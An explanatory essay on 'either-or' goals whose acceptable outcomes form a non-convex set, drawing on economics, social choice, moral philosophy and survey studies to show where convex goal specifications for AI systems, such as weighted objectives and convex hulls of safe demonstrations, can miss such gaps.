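# Either-or goals: when acceptable outcomes form a non-convex set, and what convex goal specifications miss

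## What is an either-or goal, and where does convexity come in?

An either-or goal has two or more separate acceptable outcomes and no acceptable outcome between them. Such goals fit badly with many of the methods engineers use to tell an artificial intelligence (AI) system what to do. Those methods add up weighted objectives, set limits on averages, or blend examples of good behaviour, and they all work best when anything between two good outcomes is also good, a property mathematicians call convexity.

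Two people going to another city want to travel together. They are happy to take the train or to fly, but they don't want to split up. We can write each outcome as a pair of numbers, with train tickets first and plane tickets second. Both by train is (2,0), both by plane is (0,2), and one of each is (1,1). The acceptable set, meaning all the outcomes that a person or group would accept, contains only (2,0) and (0,2) here. The two travelers would refuse (1,1), which is halfway between them.

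A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This means that if x and y are in the set, then so is t·x + (1 − t)·y for every t from 0 to 1. A solid disc is convex, but a crescent is not. The couple's acceptable set fails this test at t = ½. The unacceptable region between two acceptable outcomes is called the gap. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them; in a plane, it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. For the couple, the hull is the line segment from (2,0) to (0,2), which includes (1,1). So any convex set that describes the couple's wishes and includes both good outcomes must also include the bad one.

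Tickets come in whole numbers, so most points on that line, such as (1.5, 0.5), can't happen. Excluding only those points would be a technicality. Somebody who will accept any whole number of apples from three to six has no meaningful gap in what they accept. The couple does have one, because (1,1) can happen and they would mind it.

Two ways of "mixing" train and plane are easy to confuse. A blend is a single outcome that lies between two others, such as sending one person by each route. A lottery is a random choice between outcomes, of which exactly one happens, such as tossing a coin between two train tickets and two plane tickets. The coin toss yields (1,1) on average, the same pair as splitting up, yet the couple always travels together. A lottery can still be objectionable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), a survey of methods for agents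 with several objectives, gives the example of medical treatment, where patients would probably object to a random choice of medicines.

### Bent sets and sets in pieces

A goal can have a non-convex set of acceptable outcomes without being an either-or goal. Suppose some campers will pitch their tent anywhere along the shore of a round lake. Their acceptable set is a ring, which is not convex because the point halfway between the north and south shores is open water. But the campers can move the tent gradually around the shore from north to south without leaving the acceptable set. An L-shaped garden is also non-convex, because the straight line between its two tips crosses the neighbour's land, but a person can walk from one tip to the other without leaving the garden.

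Mathematicians call such sets connected. The couple's set is in two pieces, and no chain of small acceptable changes leads from (2,0) to (0,2). Only a set in separate pieces gives an either-or goal. When an outcome is a single number, every non-convex set is in separate pieces, because a connected set of numbers is an interval and every interval is convex. With two or more quantities, a set can be connected but not convex. Averaging can do harm even when the set is connected, since the point midway between two campsites may be in the lake.

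### Five things that may or may not be convex

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that determines what an agent does, possibly at random, in each situation. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Nobody can assign a reward by hand to every answer a language model might give, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents the method together with the rest of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

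The word "convex" turns up in this field attached to at least five different things:

- The acceptable set. "Arrive at any time between five and seven" is convex; "both by train or both by plane" is not.
- A preference ranking. It is convex if a mixture of two options is never worse than the worse of them. A person who likes bread, likes cheese, and likes some of each at least as well fits the description. The couple, who put (1,1) below both (2,0) and (0,2), do not.
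- The set of results an agent can reach. This depends on what the world offers. A travel agency that sells only packages for two can deliver (2,0) or (0,2) and nothing between, whatever its customers would like.
- The set of average results. If the same agency picks train or plane at random, with whatever odds it chooses, its average can fall anywhere on the line from (2,0) to (0,2). This set is convex, though the agency never splits a couple.
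- The set of model weights that work well, weights being the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A one-neuron network that computes w·tanh(v·x) gives the same output for w = v = 1 as for w = v = −1. Halfway between, at w = v = 0, its output is always zero.

Arguments on this subject often slide from one of these to another, so it is worth seeing how they connect.

Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, call a preference convex if, whenever x is at least as good as y, every mixture of x and y is also at least as good as y. Equivalently, for every option, the set of things at least as good as it is convex. So if a person accepts everything above some bar, and their ranking is convex, the acceptable set is convex wherever the bar stands. One gap in the set is therefore enough to show that such a person's ranking is not convex. But a set without gaps does not show that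 the ranking is convex. If the couple are so desperate to arrive that they lower the bar until even splitting up will do, all three ways of travelling become acceptable and the gap closes, but (1,1) is still at the bottom of their ranking.

When an agent may act at random, its average result can differ from every result it can actually reach. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, for fairness between objectives, that random policies can attain average results that no deterministic policy attains. For example, if two friends both want the same concert ticket, any fixed rule leaves one of them with nothing, while a coin toss gives each of them half a ticket in expectation. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives a general result for finite problems in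 which the agent never returns to an earlier state. The expected totals the agent can reach always form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid, which is the convex hull of the totals reachable without randomness or memory. This convexity comes from averaging, so it holds even when the client's goal is either-or.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves on it in one objective without loss in another. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report an earlier proof that weighted sums of objectives can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, and note that this fails in general for deterministic ones. The theorem is about average results, but people often care about the single result they get, so it doesn't show that convex methods can capture everything people want once random policies are allowed.

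In the couple's case, let an outcome have value 1 if they travel together and 0 if they do not. For the coin toss, valuing each trip first and then averaging gives ½·1 + ½·1 = 1. Averaging the trips first gives the outcome (1,1), which has value 0. A policy that always splits them up scores 0 by either method, so averaging first gives the harmless coin toss the same score as a policy the couple would hate. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calls valuing first "expected scalarised returns" and averaging first "scalarised expected returns". It recommends valuing first where people live with single outcomes, as a patient does with a treatment, and averaging first where the benefit comes from the average over many runs.

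Model weights are the example furthest from anyone's goals. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that don't affect its behaviour, such as swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections, or flipping signs as in the tanh example. These discrete symmetries produce many copies of a good solution without connecting them. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings. In some networks the copies are connected in other ways. The survey cites a proof that adding one neuron per layer to a tanh network of minimal size merges the copies into a single connected set, and experiments in which curves of low error link separately trained networks. The set of good weights may therefore be bent or in pieces. Neither finding is evidence about what people accept, because all the copies compute the same function.

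### Why assume convexity?

Convex goals are used partly because they make computation faster. On a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global one, so a search that only moves downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. In planning, Dima and colleagues ask an agent to keep the expected totals of several measured quantities inside a convex region, which they call an aspiration set. Their algorithm tracks one more reference policy than there are quantities and steers among mixtures of these policies. The computation it needs grows linearly with the number of possible transitions in the environment and polynomially with the number of quantities. It is guaranteed to succeed whenever the region overlaps with what the reference policies can reach.

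Economists have relied on convexity for a different kind of guarantee. Quah and Tang call the assumption pervasive in their field and explain that it ensures an equilibrium exists, both in markets and in games. Without it, a market may have no equilibrium. Suppose the couple are the only customers, and one train seat and one plane seat are for sale. At any pair of prices they can afford, they want two seats of one kind and none of the other, so no prices match demand to supply. Now suppose there are a thousand such couples and a thousand seats of each kind. At prices that leave the couples indifferent, five hundred can take the train and five hundred can fly, so the market clears and every couple travels together. The Shapley–Folkman lemma generalises this by showing that the average of many non-convex sets is close to convex. A railway planning for a whole city can therefore safely treat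 demand as convex, but a booking assistant that serves one couple cannot.

For AI safety, convexity is most attractive because it allows safe interpolation, meaning that anything between known good cases is good too. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They start with demonstrations by safe policies, meaning policies whose expected total cost stays under some unknown limit. If two safe policies have expected costs J₁ and J₂, then choosing the first at random with probability λ and the second otherwise has expected cost λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂, which is also under the limit. They describe each policy by the expected totals of certain measured features, such as a car's speed or position, take the convex hull of the demonstrations, and prove that every policy inside it is safe. They also prove that no larger set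 can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

In tests on ten-by-ten grid worlds, the method consistently produced safe policies, while none of the rival methods that infer a reward from behaviour did. In a driving simulation, it learned from left and right turns at an intersection and then drove straight across within the constraints. However, it sometimes defaulted to standing still when its optimiser found no permitted policy.

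The proof assumes that every cost is a linear function of the measured features, and the couple's case shows why that assumption matters. Suppose the only features are the numbers of train and plane tickets, and the demonstrations are one policy that always books (2,0) and one that always books (0,2). Their convex hull contains the average (1,1), so a policy that splits the couple every time counts as safe. No linear cost in ticket numbers can stay under a limit at (2,0) and (0,2) but exceed it at (1,1), so the couple's objection to being split doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption. Adding a third feature that counts journeys apart solves the problem, but someone has to know to include it. Both demonstrations score 0 on that feature, as does any coin toss between them, while the policy that always splits the couple scores 1.

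## Why do gaps between acceptable outcomes arise, and where have they been found?

Gaps arise when part of one good thing and part of another are together worth less than the whole of either. Suppose a student has forty free hours and two exams that each take forty hours to prepare for. The student can pass either exam by spending all forty hours on it, but will fail both by spending twenty hours on each. Several mechanisms can produce such gaps, and some gaps close easily when circumstances change.

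### Thresholds

The student's problem is a threshold, since any effort below forty hours earns nothing. Smith and Tasnádi (2009), in *Why (and When) are Preferences Convex*, studied a version in which nobody can see how close the threshold is. A consumer buys amounts x and y of two foods. Each food contains an unknown amount of some hidden quality, such as a vitamin, and the consumer needs k units of it in total. The consumer cares only about the chance of getting enough:

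U(x, y) = P(C₁x + C₂y ≥ k)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of the vitamin in one unit of each food. In the simplest case they are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Let k = 1, and suppose the consumer has 1.5 units of food. If it is all one food, that food's quality must be at least 2/3, which has probability 0.333. With 0.75 units of each food, the two qualities must add up to at least 4/3. If we plot the two qualities as a point in a unit square, the successful points fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 2/3. The probability of success is the triangle's area, 2/9 or 0.222, so the mixture is worse than either food alone.

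With 3 units in all, the order reverses. One food alone needs a quality of at least 1/3, which has probability 0.667. With 1.5 units of each, the qualities must add up to at least 2/3. The failures now fill a triangle of area 2/9, so the chance of success is 0.778.

The order reverses because mixing makes the total vary less. A unit of food contains half a unit of the vitamin on average, so the expected total is 0.75 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, however the consumer divides the food. Mixing pulls the actual total towards that average, since a good batch of one food often makes up for a bad batch of the other. This helps a consumer whose expected total is above the threshold, but hurts one whose expected total is below it, who needs an above-average total to reach it. With exactly 2 units of food, the expected total equals the threshold, and every division has a one-half chance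 of reaching it.

To turn these chances into an acceptable set, suppose the consumer accepts any basket with at least a 30 percent chance of success. With 1.5 units in all, the formula then allows at most 0.25 units of the scarcer food. The acceptable amounts of x run from 0 to 0.25 and from 1.25 to 1.5, with a gap one unit wide between them. With 3 units in all, every division meets the 30 percent minimum. Raising the minimum to 75 percent would still leave no gap, because any x from 1 to 2 would be acceptable. The consumer needs one unit of the vitamin in both cases, and only the supply of food differs. Someone who learned what this consumer accepts during a shortage would therefore be wrong about it when food was more plentiful.

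Smith and Tasnádi prove a more general result for two equally priced foods whose qualities follow the same kind of symmetric, single-peaked distribution. As the threshold rises past the average, the best basket jumps from an even split to a single food. In their examples with unequal prices or a lopsided distribution, the best basket instead shifts gradually from a mix to a single food. They suggest that evolution shaped human tastes around such thresholds, and point to food advertisements that promise miracle cures, but they leave testing those assumptions to anthropologists. Their model shows that a gap can be rational, but it does not estimate how many people have one.

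### Coordination, indivisible goods and rival plans

Sometimes a choice is good only if it matches other people's choices. If the outcome is the share of a country's drivers who keep to the left, then 0 and 100 percent are both fine, and anything far from both is deadly. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, everybody switched on the same day.

Coordination doesn't always create a gap, though. Suppose two friends want to meet somewhere along a street, and a and b are their positions. If any meeting place will do, the acceptable pairs are those with a = b, which form a straight line segment, so the set is convex. If they want coffee and the only cafés are at the two ends of the street, only two pairs are left, with a gap between them. The friends need to match in both cases, so the gap arises because there is no acceptable meeting place between the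 cafés.

Indivisible goods create a more obvious kind of gap. Two heirs could cut a piano in half, but neither wants half a piano. They may be able to fill the gap by sharing the piano over time, in which case any division of the year might be acceptable. The gap between building a bridge and not building it is harder to fill. In participatory budgeting, residents help decide how a city spends its money. Most participatory budgeting works with whole projects at fixed costs, as Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) note in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets*, a study of opinions about public spending. Residents say yes or no to each project and have no say over how much of it to build.

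A gap can also appear because a person has two plans that need different amounts of the same thing. *Facility Location with Public Locations and Private Doubly-Peaked Costs* (2025) gives the example of parents who want either high spending on public schools, which they would then use, or low spending, so that they pay less tax and can use private schools. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose spending s runs from 0 to 10. A public school is worth s to the family, a private school is worth 4 after fees, and the family's tax is s/2. The family picks the better school, so its benefit is the larger of s and 4, minus s/2. This is 4 when s = 0, 2 when s = 4, and 5 when s = 10. If the family insists on a benefit of at least 3.5, it accepts spending of up to 1 or from 7 upwards. Between those levels, it would pay substantial tax for a public school it doesn't value much.

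Two conflicting wishes can have the same effect. *Facility Location with Double-peaked Preferences* (Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a new primary school on a parent's street. The parent wants it within walking distance, but not next door, because of the noise and the parking. The best places are a five-minute walk away in either direction. If the parent will tolerate a minute more or less, the acceptable places are two stretches of street, with the house in the gap between them. They are separate only because the street is a line. On open ground, the acceptable places would form a ring around the house, which is non-convex but still in one piece, like the lake shore where the campers pitch their tent.

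### Both children or neither

A case from moral philosophy looks very much like an either-or goal. Joe Horton introduced it in 2017 as the "all or nothing problem", and *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) describes it and responds to it. Two children face a deadly threat. A bystander can do nothing, lose both arms to save one child, or lose both arms to save both children. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one child seems wrong because the bystander could save the other as well with no further sacrifice.

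Horton then adds the principle that a person ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. It follows that a bystander who isn't going to save both children ought to save neither. Horton finds this hard to believe, since a good moral view surely wouldn't discourage anyone from saving a child.

If we count only the children saved, then 0 and 2 are acceptable and 1 is not, just as with the couple's tickets. But the cases are no longer alike when we also count the arms lost. We can write each outcome as (arms lost, children saved). Doing nothing is (0,0), saving both children is (2,2), and the point halfway between them is (1,1), which means losing one arm to save one child. The bystander doesn't have that option, and Horton's argument gives no reason to think it wrong. Losing both arms to save one child is (2,1), which isn't on the line between (0,0) and (2,2). It is a worse result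 than (2,2) for the same sacrifice.

Whether saving one child is acceptable also depends on the other options. Pummer observes that if the bystander can only do nothing or save one child, either is permissible. If she can also save both, saving only one becomes wrong, while doing nothing remains permissible. In the abstract of a talk on Horton's case, Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains that the bystander's right to keep her arms is the only interest of hers that could excuse her from a rescue. Once she has decided to give them up, she has no excuse for leaving the second child. The couple, by contrast, dislike travelling apart whether or not seats together are available.

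So whether saving only one child is acceptable depends on which other options were available, and a set of acceptable outcomes can't record that. A rescuer who had learned "two or none, but never one" from such cases would leave a child to die when only one was within reach.

The replies to Horton support the same conclusion. Horton argues that anyone willing to lose their arms to save one child has no excuse for not saving both, and that if they still won't save both, they ought to save one. Pummer objects that no sacrifice anyone actually makes would then go beyond duty, and that less would be required of people who are unwilling to help than of people who are willing. Pummer prefers to give up the principle. Suppose someone can die horribly to save a hundred children, or die in the same way to save the hundred and also another child's foot. Ignoring the foot is wrong, but it would be absurd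 to tell a person who is going to ignore it that they ought to let the hundred die.

In Pummer's view, the bystander ought to save both or neither, but if she isn't going to save both, she is permitted to save one. Saving one is wrong, yet morally better than saving none. A ranking by moral goodness rises from none to one to two, so no threshold on it could accept none and two but exclude one. The couple's ranking, by contrast, dips in the middle. Horton's case is therefore not an example of a gap between acceptable outcomes, though it is important for anyone specifying what an agent may do.

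### Two peaks in public opinion

The best-known field evidence for dips in the middle comes from politics. Political scientists often place policies on a line from left to right. A person's ranking of these policies is single-peaked if the person has one favourite point and likes policies less the further they are from it on either side. The ranking is double-peaked if it falls and then rises again between two favourites.

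In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) trace the single-peaked idea to Duncan Black in 1948. They explain that it became popular because majority votes can't form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, if everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same line. Without that condition, a cycle can arise even with three voters and three policies for a war: withdraw, carry on, or escalate.

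| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | withdraw | carry on | escalate |
| B | carry on | escalate | withdraw |
| C | escalate | withdraw | carry on |

Withdrawing beats carrying on, carrying on beats escalating, and escalating beats withdrawing, each by two votes to one. Voter C has two peaks because C ranks the middle policy last. Reordering the policies along the line wouldn't prevent this, because each policy is some voter's last choice, and whoever ranks the middle policy last has two peaks.

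Surveys have found voters like C. In *"Do Something" Politics and Double-Peaked Policy Preferences* (2014), Egan discusses a survey from 1964–1970 about what the United States should do in Vietnam. As Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues recount, a considerable fraction of the public preferred both pulling out and taking a stronger stand to the existing policy, which was to keep troops there while trying to end the war. In specially designed national surveys on other problems, including education, health care, illegal immigration and foreign oil, Egan found that many Americans preferred both a liberal and a conservative alternative to a moderate status quo. They wanted the government to do something about the problem, and cared less about which side's plan it chose.

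Double peaks were less common on issues where Americans disagree about the goal, and more common after outside events had made people worry about a problem. Both findings fit the "do something" explanation. Two rival plans to improve hospitals can both look like progress to the same voter. Where people disagree about what counts as progress, voters see the other side's plan as worse than the status quo.

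However, the middle option in these comparisons was also the current policy. People may have disliked it because it was failing, in which case they might have liked a new, equally moderate plan. The dip would then be real on the left-right line but would disappear if we added a second dimension for how well a policy works. Egan's results are strong evidence that a policy's left-right position is a poor guide to whether people will accept it, but weaker evidence that people would refuse every compromise. Also, a ranking with two peaks produces a gap between acceptable outcomes only if the person's threshold for accepting an option is above the dip and no higher than the lower peak.

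### Bidders and shoppers

Some auctions let bidders state either-or wishes directly. In a combinatorial auction, bidders offer prices for packages of items, and an exclusive-or bid lists several packages but commits the bidder to take at most one. Imagine a phone company whose equipment can use low radio frequencies or high ones, but not both at once. It offers 10 million for two low blocks or 10 million for two high blocks, and nothing for one of each. This is the same problem the couple had with tickets. Several governments have sold radio spectrum in auctions that allow these bids.

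A bid can have this form even when there is no gap. The same company could add a third offer to its list, say 9 million for one block of each kind, and the middle would be acceptable too. A package missing from the list may also be acceptable to the bidder. Ten different blocks make 1,023 possible packages, and a bidder who leaves most of them out may have run out of time. Still, the auctions show that bidders with either-or wishes are common enough for designers to cater to them.

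Marketing researchers have found a similar pattern in how shoppers cut a long list of products down to a few. A shopper might look only at laptops that are light and have a long battery life, or that have a big screen and fast graphics. A laptop that is middling in all four respects fails both tests. John Hauser and colleagues tested rules of this kind in 2010 on people choosing satellite-navigation devices. The rules predicted people's shortlists more accurately than ten rival methods did.

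That is good evidence that people screen products by sets of features, but weaker evidence of gaps. The same family of rules includes shoppers with a single list of required features, so it could predict well even if few shoppers had two lists. People also screen to save effort, so someone who skips a middling laptop in a list of two hundred might still be quite happy to own it.

### Evidence that the middle is acceptable

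Several studies suggest that gaps are uncommon, at least in politics and public spending. In the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *Moderate voters matter* (2023), the political scientist Anthony Fowler describes research he co-authored on Americans who mix liberal and conservative answers to survey questions. About three quarters of all respondents had views that fitted a single left-right line, and most of those were near the middle. About a fifth gave real answers that didn't fit the line, and perhaps one in twenty seemed to answer at random. Vaeth's *Voter Ideology* likewise says that a voter's position on the line predicts their position on most issues remarkably well.

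These results conflict with Egan's less than they seem to. A person's position on a line that runs across many issues shows which side they tend to take, but not how they would rank three policies on one issue. Most of the questions asked for a yes or no to a single proposal, so they gave people little chance to reveal a dip. The method can also mistake a dip for random answering. Fowler gives the example of somebody who supports a minimum wage of $15, opposes $14 and supports $13, and says that although some strange set of preferences could explain this, the person is more likely to be answering at random. That is a sensible guess about wages, but the same rule would count the couple buying train tickets as careless, because two and zero are fine for them and one is not. The share of apparently random answers still suggests an upper limit, since gaps that look like random answers within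 one issue can't be much more common than those answers are.

Elkind and colleagues cite studies suggesting that circular majorities are rare in real elections. Double peaks could still be common, because many voters can have dips in their preferences without producing a circular majority, even though a circular majority requires some voters with dips however we order the options along a line. If everybody ranked escalation first, withdrawal second and carrying on last, every voter would have two peaks, but escalation would win every vote.

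Amster and colleagues ran the most direct test of intermediate outcomes, by polling people in Israel. Participants first gave their ideal division of a public budget, usually among three areas. They then saw pairs of other budgets and chose one from each pair. In one poll, each of the ten pairs consisted of a random budget and a blend of that budget with the participant's ideal. For someone whose ideal was (50, 30, 20), for example, the random budget might be (10, 10, 80) and the halfway blend (30, 20, 50).

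Participants chose the blend in 88 percent of answers. Of 84 people, 40 chose it all ten times and 23 chose it nine times. In a related poll, money moved between only two of the areas at a time, so that one budget was at least as close to the ideal in every area. Of 87 people, 66 always chose the closer budget, and 79 did so at least 90 percent of the time.

A person who always prefers to move towards their ideal can't have an either-or goal. If they accept a budget, they like every budget on the straight line from it to their ideal at least as well, so the acceptable set is in one piece. The set may still be non-convex, like a five-pointed star, where a straight line from the centre to any other part stays inside the star. Most people therefore seem to have few or no gaps between the budgets they accept.

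However, the design made gaps hard to find. The polls generally avoided budgets that gave an area nothing, because people may react oddly to zeros, and they left out participants whose ideal put all the money in one area. Those are the cases where people are most likely to think "fund it properly or not at all". Ten random budgets might also all miss a narrow second peak. And ministries can usually do something useful with a little more or less money, whereas a bridge usually has to be finished to be useful.

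Answers that reject the middle need equally careful interpretation. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses a survey of 469 people in France, taken just after the June 2024 European election, to test whether political preferences are single-peaked. According to the paper, a low score on such a test may come from lack of effort or confusion about the questions, as well as from preferences that really have more than one peak. Similarly, some of the 12 percent of answers in the Israeli poll that rejected the blend may reflect real gaps, while others are surely mistakes.

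## Can a person's choices reveal a gap?

A person's choices can reveal a gap only if the person has a chance to turn down the blend. Shopping at ordinary prices never provides that chance, and a survey provides it only if its designer includes the blend as an option.

### Why shopping data can't show a dent

Suppose a walking club cares only about getting as many members as possible to travel to a meeting together. It values x train tickets and y plane tickets at max(x, y), the size of the larger party. Sixteen tickets of one kind are worth 16, but eight of each are worth only 8. Like the couple, the club ranks an even mix below either extreme.

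The club spends its whole budget on train tickets or plane tickets, whichever are cheaper. A second club that just wants to send as many people as possible, so that x train tickets and y plane tickets are worth x + y, also spends everything on the cheaper kind. At equal prices, the first club buys all of one kind. The second club has convex preferences and would happily take eight of each, but it might also buy all of one kind, because every combination it can afford is equally good to it. If it does, a record of prices and purchases can't show which club made it.

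A graph shows why this happens, with train tickets along the bottom, plane tickets up the side, and shading over every combination that is at least as good as some standard. The shading fills the upper right, since more tickets are better. Suppose its lower edge has a dent between two bumps. A budget at fixed prices is a straight line. As the budget grows, the line moves outwards from the bottom left corner and first touches the shading at a bump. Changing the prices tilts the line, which can move the point of contact from one bump to the other, but never into the dent. So the shopper never picks anything from the dent, and the same purchases would fit a ranking with the dent filled in.

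Afriat's theorem, from 1967, makes this general. It concerns a finite list of a shopper's purchases and the prices at the time. If the shopper buys x when y costs no more, x counts as at least as good as y, and if y costs less, x counts as strictly better. The purchases are consistent if these judgments never form a loop containing a strict step, such as x being at least as good as y while y is strictly better than x. Any consistent list fits a preference that is increasing, continuous and convex, so such data can never contradict the assumption of convexity. Philip Reny showed in 2015 that a consistent infinite list also fits an increasing, convex preference, although that preference may have to be discontinuous.

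### Prices that rise with quantity

Quah and Tang trace the problem to the shape of the budget. With ordinary prices, the combinations a shopper can't afford form a convex set, and whenever they do, a convex preference can explain any consistent choices. Bulk discounts don't help, because they bend the edge of the budget inwards and leave the unaffordable set convex. But if each extra ticket costs more than the last, the edge bends outwards, and choices can test whether the preference is convex.

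For example, suppose the first ten train tickets cost 1 each and any further ones cost 2, and plane tickets are priced the same way. The first club has 22 to spend. One month it buys sixteen train tickets, and the next month it buys sixteen plane tickets. Both times it could have bought ten of each for 20. Eight of each is worse than ten of each, so the club must like eight of each less than either of its purchases. But eight of each is halfway between those purchases, so no convex preference fits these choices.

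Castillo and Freer (2022), in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, used budgets of this shape in a laboratory. They paid 65 students to type in figures from an old Peruvian census. Each student chose one contract from each of twenty menus, then carried out one of the chosen contracts. Each menu offered ten contracts, for one to ten tasks. Each extra task added less pay than the one before, and in one menu the second task added $4.42 and the tenth 59 cents. A student who takes a while to get used to the work might prefer both two tasks and ten tasks to six, which would be a dent.

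A person with convex preferences who picks a contract from a curved menu would pick the same one from a straight budget line that just touches the curve at that contract. Castillo and Freer therefore replaced each curve with such a line and checked the choices for loops. To allow for mistakes, they required only about 14 of a student's 20 choices to fit. Fifty of the 65 students passed the test for any preference in which more pay and less work are better, and 41 of those fifty also passed the test for a convex one. On average, the best-fitting preference of any shape accounted for 77 percent of a student's choices and the best-fitting convex one for 74 percent, a difference of less than one choice in 20.

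Convexity fit the students' choices much less well when combined with another common assumption, that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person, however much work they do. The choices of 43 of the 50 students fit that assumption alone, but only 24 of those 43 still fit when preferences also had to be convex. So the amount of non-convexity economists find depends partly on their other assumptions. The students also chose between ordinary amounts of work and pay, where nobody had a particular reason to expect a gap. Eleven of the 65 chose the same number of tasks every time, which is consistent with every theory and so can't help test them.

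Straight budgets can also reveal a gap when people don't always want more. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* extends Afriat's theorem to surveys in which each respondent has one favourite set of answers within the scale. Respondents answer the same questions repeatedly under different constraints. For example, someone answering two questions scored from 0 to 10 might have two favourites, (2,8) and (8,2). When the answers must add up to ten, this person gives (2,8) one time and (8,2) another. When the two answers must be equal, the person gives (5,5), the closest available point to both favourites. No single favourite fits all three answers. Someone whose only favourite was (5,5) would have chosen it the first two times, and someone whose only favourite was (9,9) would have chosen that the third time. In the French survey, respondents faced 19 such constraints, and a single favourite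 could account for 82 percent of the average person's answers. The other 18 percent could be mistakes or signs that the person has two favourites.

### The separating property

Quah and Tang have devised a test that works on any list of comparisons, including answers to a questionnaire. It relies on the fact that if a person's ranking is convex, any mixture of options from a finite menu must be at least as good as the person's least favourite option on that menu.

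A menu has the separating property if at least one option on it could be the worst, meaning that the person hasn't ranked it strictly above anything in the menu's convex hull. If the person has ranked every option strictly above something in the hull, no convex ranking fits their comparisons. Quah and Tang also prove the converse, that some convex ranking fits all the comparisons if every finite menu has the separating property.

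The couple prefer both (2,0) and (0,2) to (1,1). If a menu consists of (2,0) and (0,2), its convex hull is the line segment between them, which includes (1,1). Neither option can then be the worst point in the hull, so the menu fails.

Suppose the couple had only told us that (2,0) beats (1,1). Then (0,2) could be the worst option, and a couple who simply like trains would have given the same answer. If we had only asked them to compare (2,0) with (0,2), no answer could have ruled out a convex ranking. More generally, if no option in a list is a mixture of the others, any answers without loops fit a convex ranking, so the test can reveal a gap only when the list includes a mixture.

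Quah and Tang use weaker answers, such as "the train is at least as good as the plane", by enlarging the hull. They add everything the person ranks at least as high as something already in it, take the convex hull again, and repeat. Suppose the couple say that the train, (2,0), is at least as good as the plane, (0,2), and that the plane is better than splitting up, (1,1). A menu containing only the plane then fails the test. The train is added because it is at least as good as the plane, and the hull of the two includes splitting up, which the couple like less than the plane. So once we know which of two good outcomes a person likes less, we need only compare the blend with that one.

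Testing two options at a time can miss a gap. Suppose three friends can all take the train, all fly or all take the coach, and they prefer each of these to travelling separately, one by each means. The outcomes, written as numbers of (train, plane, coach) tickets, are (3,0,0), (0,3,0), (0,0,3) and (1,1,1). The point (1,1,1) isn't on the line between any two of the others, so every menu of two has the separating property. But (1,1,1) is the average of all three, so the menu of three doesn't have the property.

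Quah and Tang start with all the options that beat something, cross out those that could be the worst, and repeat with what is left. If they cross out everything, a convex ranking fits. If they reach a round where they can't cross out any of the remaining options, no convex ranking fits. With twenty options, this takes at most twenty rounds, while checking every possible menu would mean checking over a million.

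A failed test proves only that the person ranks some blend of two options below both of them. To establish a gap in what the person accepts, we also have to ask whether they would refuse that blend.

### Mixtures of lotteries

Quah and Tang applied the test to data that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had collected from 103 people. Each person saw 37 pairs of lotteries, and each lottery had four equally likely money prizes. For each pair, they could choose either lottery or a mixture that gave the first one a quarter, a half or three quarters of the probability. Quah and Tang assumed the chosen option was at least as good to that person as the other four. They asked how many people's choices fitted a preference that also respected one of two rules about money.

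The first rule is first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another in this sense if, for every sum of money, it is at least as likely as the other to pay that sum or more, and for some sum it is more likely. A coin toss between $10 and $20 dominates a coin toss between $5 and $20, and anyone who prefers more money to less would choose it.

The second rule, second-order stochastic dominance, adds up those chances. F(t) is the chance that the first lottery pays t or less, and G(t) is the same chance for the second. The first lottery dominates the second if the area under F from the lowest prize up to x is no larger than the area under G for every x, and smaller for some x. When the two lotteries pay the same on average, the dominant one is less risky. Neither $10 for certain nor a coin toss between $5 and $15 first-order dominates the other, but the $10 second-order dominates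 the toss, so anyone averse to risk would take the $10.

Under the first rule, convexity added nothing. Exactly 100 of the 103 people fitted some preference, and the same 100 fitted a convex one. After Quah and Tang removed at most one choice per person, all 103 fitted both. Under the second rule, convexity did make a difference:

| Choices removed per person, at most | People who fit some preference | People who fit a convex preference |
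|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | 46 | 34 |
| 2 | 72 | 57 |
| 3 | 82 | 74 |
| 4 | 92 | 80 |

With at most one choice removed, twelve people's choices fitted a risk-averse preference but not a convex one. Quah and Tang treat convexity here as a sign of caution, and suggest that caution and risk aversion may be separate traits. The contrast between the two dominance rules also has a more mechanical explanation. The choices counted only as weak preferences, so every strict comparison had to come from the dominance rule. Second-order dominance ranks many more pairs of lotteries than first-order dominance does, which gives more chances to detect non-convexity.

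None of this is evidence about gaps between outcomes, because a mixture of two lotteries is another lottery, not a blend of their outcomes. The couple would accept a coin toss between train and plane, so they could have convex preferences over lotteries and still have an either-or goal.

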